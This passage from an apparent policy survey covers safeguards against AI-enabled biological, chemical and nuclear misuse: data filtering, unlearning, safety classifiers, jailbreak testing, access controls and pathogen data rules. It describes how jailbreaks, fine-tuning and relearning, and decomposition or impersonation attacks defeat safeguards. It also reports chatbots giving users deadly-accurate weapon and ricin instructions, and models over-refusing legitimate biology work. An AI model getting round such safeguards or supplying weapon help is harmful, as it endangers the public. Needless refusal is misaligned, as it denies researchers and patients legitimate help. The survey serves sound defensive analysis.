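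Most of the harm fell on lawful users. Everyone using Fable 5 lost access to it, and the partners who were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws lost it for two weeks. The order may have made these partners less secure, because attackers could still use other models while defenders had lost their best one. Foreign customers also learned that an American official can switch off a hosted model without notice, a risk that *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) examines from the perspective of countries that depend on such models.

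The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised it as free of borders. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) see the timing as a deliberate response, although Z.ai must have built the model well before the order. They report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many different models and its customers shop around, so the Chinese share is probably lower elsewhere.

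An American licence requirement can't recall those models. Whether that made the June order pointless depends on which ability the government wanted to contain. Anthropic's tests indicate that Kimi K2.7 could already do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do, so that ability was already available abroad. The tests don't show that any foreign model could match Mythos 5 with its safeguards off, and Anthropic says that none could. If only one company has an ability, an export control can keep it from foreign governments for as long as that company stays ahead and keeps the weights secure. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that China could restrict its companies' future models as well, which would make such a lead last longer.

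The official who spoke to Axios had roughly that in mind when they wanted a few weeks to strengthen the government's defences. Delay is a reasonable aim if defenders can use the time. The June order would have served that aim better if it had exempted the organisations repairing critical software on the first day instead of the fifteenth.

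## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

The laws described so far restrict the people and companies that pass on dangerous knowledge. A developer can act earlier by filtering dangerous documents out of a model's training data. Filtering doesn't require knowing who the user is or what they want, and it remains partly effective after the developer publishes the weights, when most other safeguards stop working.

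### Filtering the training data

The developer must first define what to remove, which is difficult because dangerous and useful biology overlap so much. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of test questions for biological safeguards, sorts biology into tiers. The top tier, Catastrophe Avoidance, is a tiny share of biomedical knowledge that developers should leave out of the training data entirely. It is separate from broader dual-use topics and from harmless or borderline biology.

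Several leading companies say they filter their training data, but none had published precise details of what they removed or how well this worked when *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) came out. In that paper, a team from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford described their own filter. They avoided having to define dangerous knowledge by targeting an existing benchmark, WMDP-Bio, whose multiple-choice questions cover knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself.

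To flag documents, the researchers had a language model draw up a list of keywords from 24,453 texts on the benchmark's subjects, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of them. This search took little computation and cleared more than 91% of documents. Words like "pathogen" also appear in harmless text, so a small language model trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples then read the flagged documents and judged which ones belonged to the forbidden subject. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

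O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights). Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model's training data was unfiltered, and the others were trained on filtered versions. The strictest filter skipped the second review and removed every flagged document, about one in twelve of all documents, far more than the tiny proportion in *BioTIER*'s top tier. When they used the review to filter selected texts for a final phase of training, it kept nearly half of the flagged documents.

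Tests of what a model doesn't know have to account for guessing. Picking the longest answer got 46% of the WMDP-Bio questions right, compared with 25% for guessing at random. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version of the test, they made the model rate each answer separately instead of comparing all four, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't lower their scores on common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

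These tests would probably miss a loss of knowledge that mattered only to vaccine researchers. Filtering also had little biology knowledge to remove, since O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it got half of the WMDP-Bio questions right.

A mostly harmless document can contain one dangerous paragraph, and a filter that works on whole documents has to either keep that paragraph or discard the harmless text with it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for weapons knowledge and tried to keep their models good at the neighbouring subject of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about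 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because commercial models are much larger than the ones tested. The models did get slightly worse at biology.

A topic label is only a rough guide to what a text teaches a model. *Bergson* (2026) introduces a tool that traces a model's abilities back to its training data, and tests it on a Deep Ignorance model that had since been taught some of the missing biology. Removing the tokens the tool picked out raised the model's error on biosecurity questions 21 times as much as removing random tokens. A future filter might select text this way.

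Filtering training data seems to work better for keeping facts out of a model than for preventing harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to prompt into producing it, perhaps because a model has to recognise toxic text to avoid it. Instructions for a weapon are different because they depend on precise details that appear in relatively few documents.

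### What a filtered model can still find out

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that it is given in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 questions about dangerous biology, each with a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. A model connected to a search engine could find such papers itself.

O'Brien and colleagues think that a filtered model with a search engine offers limited uplift, because the user could have run the same search. The Scale AI study casts some doubt on this, since its novices did far better with AI than with the internet alone. But those models had also learned biology in training, so the study can't show how much a filtered model would help. For a hosted model, the ability to read retrieved text can even be an advantage, because the provider can connect the model to a database of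 sensitive material only for trusted users.

Filters also miss some of what they are meant to remove, and a model can learn a surprising amount from it. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from occasional short quotations in English documents.

### Why filtering matters most for open-weight models

The provider of a hosted model can tolerate these gaps because it can also check requests and block answers. Once the weights are released, someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the safety classifier and use brief fine-tuning to undo the model's training to refuse.

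Unlearning is an attempt to get the benefit of filtering without training a new model. The developer trains a finished model further to remove a chosen body of knowledge while keeping the rest. RMU, a leading method, randomizes the model's internal response to the forbidden subject and is designed to preserve its response to everything else. Unlearning costs far less than retraining from scratch, and a developer can use it when tests reveal a problem late.

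Unlearning has so far mostly hidden knowledge instead of removing it. In a test described in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), researchers made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on some of them, and then asked about the others. With leading unlearning methods, more than 88% of the knowledge came back. Since the retraining hadn't covered those facts, they must still have been in the model. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), reports the conclusion that unlearning is no more robust than ordinary refusal training. Even fine-tuning on unrelated text can bring the knowledge back, so a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own documents might undo the safeguard by accident.

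Filtering a model's training data holds up better against later fine-tuning than adding safeguards after training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, in 10,000 small updates to the weights. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful material.

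Circuit breaking's one advantage was that it stopped models from using dangerous text supplied to them. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with filtering, though no combination they tried withstood someone who both fine-tuned the model and supplied such text.

Rathi and Radford's results are less favourable to filtering whole documents. In their largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU, whereas undoing the removal of individual tokens took 13 times as much. Medicine comes up in many kinds of ordinary writing, so their document filter may have missed more medical content than O'Brien's filter missed on its narrower subject.

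Even the filters with better results offer modest protection when measured by the cost of undoing them. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the Deep Ignorance filter would take less than $100 of computing time. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to fine-tune a model briefly could probably do so for longer. They expect collecting suitable text to be harder, and note that the WMDP materials cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure includes writing the test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need, and they guess that the text alone would cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. The documents a filter removes would be a convenient source of this text, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld them when they published their models and code.

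Filtering the training data works best against someone who downloads a model and just asks it questions. It only delays someone who has the right documents and knows how to train a model. Refusals and classifiers on an open-weight model don't reliably cause even that delay, so filtering matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

Some researchers are trying to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of the model during training, so that the developer can delete that part before release. Maiwald and colleagues note that one training run would then produce two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. Ordinary practice can be much simpler. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a November 2026 model whose developers filtered out personal data and "not safe for work" content, and left detection of individual harms to later versions.

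### Biological design models

Biological design models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary writing. They can predict what a mutation will do or propose new sequences. According to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), a Stanford team reported in August 2026 that it had designed a synthetic virus with generative AI. Developers usually release these models with open weights, and filtering the training data is the standard safeguard.

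The best-known case is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, Stanford and other partners announced in February 2025. It learned from about 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants, to "preempt the use of Evo for the development of bioweapons" (Iraola Iribarren, 2026, *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens*). The omission worked in that Evo 2 made poor predictions about human viruses.

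Later training restored at least some of the lost ability. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans. The model got better at predicting other, unseen human viruses and at recognising variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. How much of the lost ability this restored is unknown, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

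The model may have contained more dangerous knowledge from the start than its output suggested. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that a filtered model may already contain useful signals about dangerous traits, which a simple statistical tool can read even if the model's ordinary output is poor. If so, the model had learned something about the excluded viruses from the organisms its developers left in the training data.

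Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch, some with viral proteins in the training data and some without. The models trained without them were worse on viral proteins but about as good on other proteins, and the gap on viral proteins grew with model size. Further training on the removed proteins closed the gap for less than $80, even for the largest model.

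The average also hides differences between virus families. In the largest model, most of the decline in predicting the effects of viral mutations came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. There was almost no decline for the family that includes influenza. A filter can therefore look effective overall but do very little about a virus that people worry about. Training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins also recovered between a third and nearly two-thirds of the lost ability, depending on the test.

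A more hopeful finding came from the more basic task of predicting protein sequences. To predict a viral family's sequences well, the models mostly needed data from that family, and data from other families couldn't make up for it. A filter might therefore last much longer if the data needed to undo it were hard to get, but most of that data is currently public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them.

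### The proposal to restrict new pathogen data

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., 2026), published in *Science* in February, proposes that governments limit access to a narrow band of new data about pathogens, much as they limit access to medical records. In connection with a conference on biotechnology, more than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of controlling data to prevent misuse of AI, though news reports said they had endorsed the framework itself.

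A companion paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Unrestricted |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with logs of who uses the data |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with accredited identities |
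| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the particular use |
| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known strains | Screening in advance, with the strictest security |

The upper levels focus on data that link a virus's genes to its behaviour. The companion paper assumes that a model can't easily infer that link from sequences alone.

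Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the detailed rules. Scientists would classify their own projects before collecting any data, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The companion paper proposes a new board partly because an agency that funds research might not judge it neutrally. If Congress is slow, the paper recommends letting the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, write the first version of the rules. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who worked on both papers, had asked Congress in December 2025 to have the White House science office formalise a framework (Pannu, 2025).

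Researchers would use the most sensitive data inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that they send their programs to. The data stay there, and staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already work this way with English patient records. If someone trained an AI model on the most hazardous data, its raw weights would have to stay inside too, so an academic group couldn't publish the model as the Evo 2 team did.

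The rules would cover privately funded scientists as well as those with government grants, which would bring biology closer to the nuclear rules on Restricted Data. If the rules stopped scientists from publishing results they had produced with their own money, a court might treat this as a prior restraint. Grant conditions would be easier to defend but would leave out private companies.

Openness matters most at the start of an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who otherwise admires the proposal, looks at early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January, and vaccine makers were using this and related data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the early research on how the virus entered cells and evaded antibodies might have fallen into levels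 3 and 4. The *Science* paper recommends lifting restrictions during an outbreak, but a panel would have had to do so before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. Automatically exempting any new human virus would avoid the delay, but it would also release the data when the virus was least understood.

The same academic had already argued in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that restricting access can hurt scientists' careers. University promotion committees reward scientists for open publications, code and models, and it took years to persuade them to count software at all. A scientist who keeps a model or dataset behind controls has less open work to present to these committees and has to pay to run the access system.

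According to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), the *Science* paper says governments should make sure biosecurity doesn't shut out researchers from poorer institutions or countries. The companion paper asks Congress to fund a shared secure system so that small laboratories can comply, but suggests user fees could help cover its running costs. Those fees would most burden the researchers the proposal is meant to protect, and an American system might not admit foreign researchers.

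The proposal also leaves existing data alone, because nobody can withdraw what is already on the open web. Its value therefore depends on how much future models will need measurements not yet made. The companion paper acknowledges that several models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will survive and spread, and says that the levels would need revising if models can learn enough that way. Extending strict controls to ordinary sequences would affect far more scientists, and large collections of those sequences are already public.

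## Blocking dangerous answers with refusals and classifiers

A developer that leaves dangerous knowledge in a hosted model can still stop the model from giving it out by checking what users ask and what the model answers. These checks can fail by letting a dangerous answer through or by blocking an answer to a student, doctor or programmer with a good reason to ask. Making one failure rarer usually makes the other more common.

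### The path of one request

When a user asks a hosted chatbot how to make a chemical weapon, the model itself may refuse because its developer has trained it on examples of dangerous requests and rewarded it for turning them down. OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could harm people, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. Refusal training adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model, but whether the model refuses depends heavily on how the user words the request. OpenAI's staff found early on that ChatGPT sometimes stopped following its rules during long conversations, according to *WSJ*, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's summary of a newspaper investigation.

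Some developers therefore add safety classifiers. One checks the request before the main model starts to answer, and another checks the answer while the model is writing it. Because chatbots display text as they produce it, the second classifier estimates after each token the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a set threshold, though the user may already have read the beginning.

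When a classifier flags a request, the provider can refuse it or hand it to a weaker model. At launch, Claude Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts, and sent flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tells users when this happens. Harmless users still get a decent answer, and malicious users get only what the weaker model would have provided anyway. More than 95% of early Fable 5 sessions involved no transfer, according to Anthropic, though a biologist would have encountered transfers far more often than a novelist.

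The provider can also review conversations afterwards and suspend accounts. This can reveal an attack spread over many requests, none of which looks alarming alone. To make such review possible, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and its strongest models for 30 days, including business customers' data. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a system, announced with the next version, in which these customers store the data on their own cloud servers and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can have Anthropic store nothing, which leaves only the checks made during the conversation.

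### Where to set the threshold

A classifier outputs a score, and the provider decides how high the score must be before the system blocks anything. Suppose a hypothetical service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. If its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest, it blocks 99 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones each day.

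Although the classifier is right more than 99% of the time, only about one in 500 blocked requests is harmful, because harmless requests are so much more common. A block is therefore very weak evidence against a user. If an employee spent five minutes on each blocked request, reviewing one day's blocks would take more than 4,000 hours, or the work of about 520 people.

Now suppose the provider raises the threshold, and the classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. The number of harmless requests blocked falls to about 5,000, and the number of harmful ones missed rises from 1 to 10. Compared with this setting, the stricter one stops nine more harmful requests a day and blocks 45,000 more harmless ones, or 5,000 for each harmful request stopped. Blocking that many harmless requests is easy to justify if one of the nine users could start a pandemic,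 but hard to justify if they want a recipe that is in any toxicology textbook.

The 99% figure also overstates the protection the classifier provides, because attackers try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, since a trick that has worked once will probably work again. However, building a weapon requires many answers, and a hundred blocked requests from one account are easy to notice.

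### Constitutional classifiers and their successors

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method behind Anthropic's classifiers. The researchers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and what it should block, such as help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then writes large numbers of requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers translate and reword these, add known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, they can edit the constitution and generate fresh examples without waiting for real attacks.

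The classifiers were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most dangerous questions in a field. Making a weapon takes detailed and correct answers at many steps, so a trick that extracts one answer is of limited use. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, offered up to $15,000, and set ten questions about CBRN weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One participant appeared to succeed, but only because a software fault sent up to 128 more tokens of text after the classifier had flagged the answer.

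The system that passed this test refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Sharma and colleagues then built a more lenient one, which raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The method's reputation therefore combines results from two systems, with thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak from the first and very few extra refusals from the second.

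In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in the earlier design. It used one classifier to check the request and another to check the answer, and some attacks looked harmless when the two were checked separately. They replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the request that led to it. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, but two cases are too few to be sure of the difference.

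The exchange classifier took about 50% more computation to run than the old pair. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by putting a lighter classifier in front of it, which checks all traffic and passes on about a tenth. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because the lighter classifier only refers requests rather than refusing them. In the final version, it is a linear probe, which takes numbers that the main model has already computed while writing, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability. The researchers train it on averages over several consecutive tokens so that one odd word doesn't get a whole answer flagged.

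In a test that ran silently on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of requests and used one-fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. In the invented service above, that rate would mean about 5,000 blocked requests a day. Paid testers spent over 1,700 hours on the system without finding a universal jailbreak. But experts outside the paid programme, using automated tools and great effort, found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, so the paid testers' failure is only moderate evidence of safety.

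A successful jailbreak can make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a set of very hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. A novice would struggle to tell which answers the jailbreak had made worse. The researchers were worried by the gap between the two scores because it suggests attackers can find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

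### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic deliberately set a very strict threshold for Fable 5's classifiers. Some requests about computer security are plainly harmless, and some, such as building a chain of software exploits, are plainly dangerous. Others are ambiguous because they involve work that both attackers and defenders do, such as looking for vulnerabilities. The classifiers block the dangerous and ambiguous requests, as well as a band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic calls the safety margin. Most jailbreaks are narrow, and when the margin is wide, a narrow jailbreak tends to unlock something within it while the dangerous work stays blocked.

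Anthropic puts the Amazon researchers' technique, which led to the June export order, in this minor category. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had complained that the model was too restrictive even before Anthropic trained a stricter classifier to block the technique. The new classifier blocks this one technique over 99% of the time, but that rate is a poor guide to how well it will block new ones. Testers had found no universal jailbreak before the launch, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

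The margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all questions blocked. Two months later, the company explained why in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Its tests indicated that the model could significantly help a malicious user, and legitimate work often looks like weapons work. For example, the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began with toxic components of snake venom. Building a precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so Anthropic started with a crude one and refined it while people used the model.

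By August, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution with advice from inside and outside experts, describing harmless uses in detail, and had retrained the classifier. Biology-related transfers to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Patients can now ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or lab results, and doctors get more help with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so only people with special access can use Fable 5 for professional drug research. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. The 85% figure doesn't measure how many dangerous requests now get through, so it can't be used to check that claim.

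Fable 5.1 similarly relaxed restrictions on cybersecurity. Programmers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session, partly because the company now lets the model find vulnerabilities, though it still redirects requests to write exploits. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June, so within months Anthropic was advertising a use it had previously blocked.

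### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

The June dispute was largely about whether one jailbreak mattered, and the industry had no agreed way to decide. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

| Criterion | Less severe | More severe |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak speeds up even experts significantly |
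| Breadth of capability gain | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many different targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is well known and available online |

Capability gain measures the uplift from a single jailbreak. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on this measure, since weaker models could do the same. It might score higher on ease because, by the company's account, the prompt was simple. The overall rating therefore depends on how the four scores are combined, which the June draft left open. Adding them would be a mistake, since a jailbreak that provides nothing new is harmless no matter how easy it is.

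Discoverability is the least stable of the four. A technique that only one specialist knows becomes available to everyone once someone posts it, so a jailbreak with a low score may need fixing as urgently as one with a high score. Developers who rate jailbreaks of their own products also have a conflict of interest, because a low rating spares them a costly response. Anthropic has promised to begin countermeasures against the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate a power grid, as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock.

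### A filter tested by the holder of the secrets

Anthropic built its nuclear classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, because the company can't see the secret weapon designs that the classifier has to protect. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic.

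Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. It couldn't share its users' conversations with the NNSA, which couldn't share its secrets, so Anthropic generated artificial prompts for testing, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic used the agency's corrections to refine it. The classifier labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly, detecting 94.8% of those about nuclear weapons and raising no false alarms.

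Those percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, which leaves roughly 80 harmless ones. Even with no false alarms on 80 prompts, the true rate for harmless conversations about nuclear subjects could still be 3%. When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of real traffic, it wrongly flagged people who were discussing the news during a crisis in the Middle East. A further step, in which an AI system summarises groups of flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

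The NNSA's involvement makes the labels more trustworthy than any Anthropic could have written alone, but it doesn't give the company a way to recognise a secret. The classifier flags worrying conversations, and the list behind it presumably leaves out whatever was too sensitive to share, so a correct design detail in reply to an innocent question might pass unnoticed. Anthropic offered the approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The approach would be harder to copy in biology, because no single agency holds the dangerous knowledge.

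### Dangerous answers from ChatGPT

Failures in ordinary use are harder to study than failures in tests, because only the provider has the conversations. In an early demonstration in 2023, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who has long warned about synthetic biology, asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death, and it gave accurate instructions. A colleague took a box of the unassembled components to a White House meeting, as The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) recounts.

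On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that members of the public had also received such answers. After OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users around the world asked it how to make biological weapons and poisons, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). Some received step-by-step instructions that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. According to Pearl's *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026), experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI said most of the requests were about poisons.

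OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't inform the authorities. Antena 3 reports that one of the users had received detailed instructions for making the poison ricin and later wrote about wanting to kill their parents.

The newspaper also described arguments inside OpenAI about how often the model should refuse. OpenAI had rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with little education create biological hazards. The company lowered the rating that autumn, although employees kept finding troubling answers. Executives told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, for fear of blocking health researchers, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. That fear is reasonable, as Fable 5's first weeks showed, but OpenAI's threshold meant accepting more dangerous answers.

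OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain dangerous biological information. It said it notifies the authorities when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Based on the newspaper's account, it is hard to see why the user who wrote about killing their parents didn't meet that standard. Federal law let the company decide whether to report the user.

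These findings don't give a failure rate, because the number of similar requests that ChatGPT refused isn't public. ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day, so a few hundred users over a year are a far smaller share than the harmful requests in the worked example, but that count includes only the users OpenAI noticed. People also asked Claude, Gemini and Grok similar questions, and it is unclear how many wanted a weapon and how many were testing the chatbot's limits. Pearl's article suggests that reliable books are probably still more dangerous than AI models. The Active Site trial supports this for viruses, since AI from the same period gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory, but the trial didn't cover poisons.

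In these cases, the refusals and any automatic blocks failed to stop ChatGPT from giving the instructions. OpenAI found the accounts in a later review and closed them. Suspending an account can stop follow-up questions, at least until the user opens another account or switches to a different chatbot.

### Official measurements of robustness

The UK's AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. They have found one in every system the institute has tested, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). Of two leading models released six months apart, the newer one took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for biological misuse.

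In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, gave the underlying times as about ten minutes for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer one. The ratio is an imperfect comparison because the testers broke the older model with a public attack they already knew, and starting from nothing would have taken them longer. The institute also cautions that it measures whether the model complies, and that a compliant answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to understand.

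Protection varies widely within a single model. Davies described one that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about half an hour to five hours. Davies attributes the large gains in protection to deliberate investment in classifiers and extra training. In a competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attacks, so companies can't expect a smarter model to make up for a lack of that investment.

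A seven-hour delay is a real obstacle to an impulsive poisoner but a minor one to a government's weapons programme. It protects against amateurs only while the technique stays private, because once an expert publishes a working jailbreak, anyone can copy it in minutes until the developer blocks it. Davies reports that attackers have so far responded to each improvement in safeguards with more sophisticated methods.

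## Giving sensitive answers only to verified users

A vaccine researcher might ask a chatbot which features human antibodies recognise on a virus's surface, and someone who wants to design a virus that antibodies miss might ask the same question. A safety classifier receives the same words from both, so no threshold can separate them. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) argues that the provider therefore needs reliable information about the person asking.

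Users can describe themselves in the conversation, but they can easily lie. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a user in China got Claude's help with an anti-torpedo weapon while posing as an American defence manufacturer. Attackers can also use a decomposition attack, in which they split a dangerous question into ordinary ones and put the answers together themselves. Better resistance to jailbreaks doesn't help much against this, because the model is supposed to answer each of the ordinary questions.

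### Wybitul's design

Wybitul, a researcher at ETH Zurich, proposes that AI systems refuse borderline questions by default and let users unlock categories of knowledge by proving who they are. Experts would first break a subject such as growing a dangerous pathogen into smaller pieces of knowledge, and rate each by how often people use it for harmless and harmful ends. In Wybitul's example, anyone can get basic biology, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and the question about viral surfaces requires a biosafety certificate. The Chemical Weapons Convention already makes a similar division by listing the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the finished agents. Some knowledge may be harder to divide this way, because legitimate researchers need every piece of it.

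After the model writes an answer, the system classifies the answer by category and checks whether the user has the credential for that category. The system either releases the answer or refuses and tells the user which credential is missing. If the classification is uncertain, the system could log the exchange in more detail and review the answer before releasing it.

Much of the technology this requires already exists. Commercial services check identities for under $2 a user, and classifiers like Anthropic's screen answers. But Wybitul notes that nobody had tested any method for sorting answers into these risk categories. Training a separate model for each level of access would be the most secure approach, but a provider might have to maintain dozens of versions.

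Wybitul's own suggestion is theoretical. It would store each category of knowledge in a small module inside the model, and an external check would block the answer if a question from a user not verified for that category activated the module. An attacker who kept the module off would avoid the check, but the model would then answer without that knowledge.

Wybitul considers verification a strict improvement when a provider would otherwise refuse everyone, because a user who won't show a passport is no worse off than before. This holds for users, but everyone else is no worse off only if the checks keep out nearly all attackers, since anyone who obtains the right credential can now get an answer that was previously unavailable.

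A more obvious drawback of requiring credentials is the burden on people asking questions that chatbots now answer freely. Wybitul estimated this burden from a million anonymised Claude conversations and found that even a crude system covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests. The sample came from free and Pro subscriptions, so it left out drug companies that use Claude through business accounts. The average also obscures how uneven the burden would be, since most people would never face the checks that a virologist would face all day.

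### What OpenAI and Anthropic check

The companies' programmes are simpler than this design. They mostly verify a person or organisation once for a whole field, then loosen the safeguards on their account. For example, Anthropic offers vetted users Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. OpenAI has made specialised models for such users, including GPT-5.4-Cyber for computer security and GPT-Rosalind for biology.

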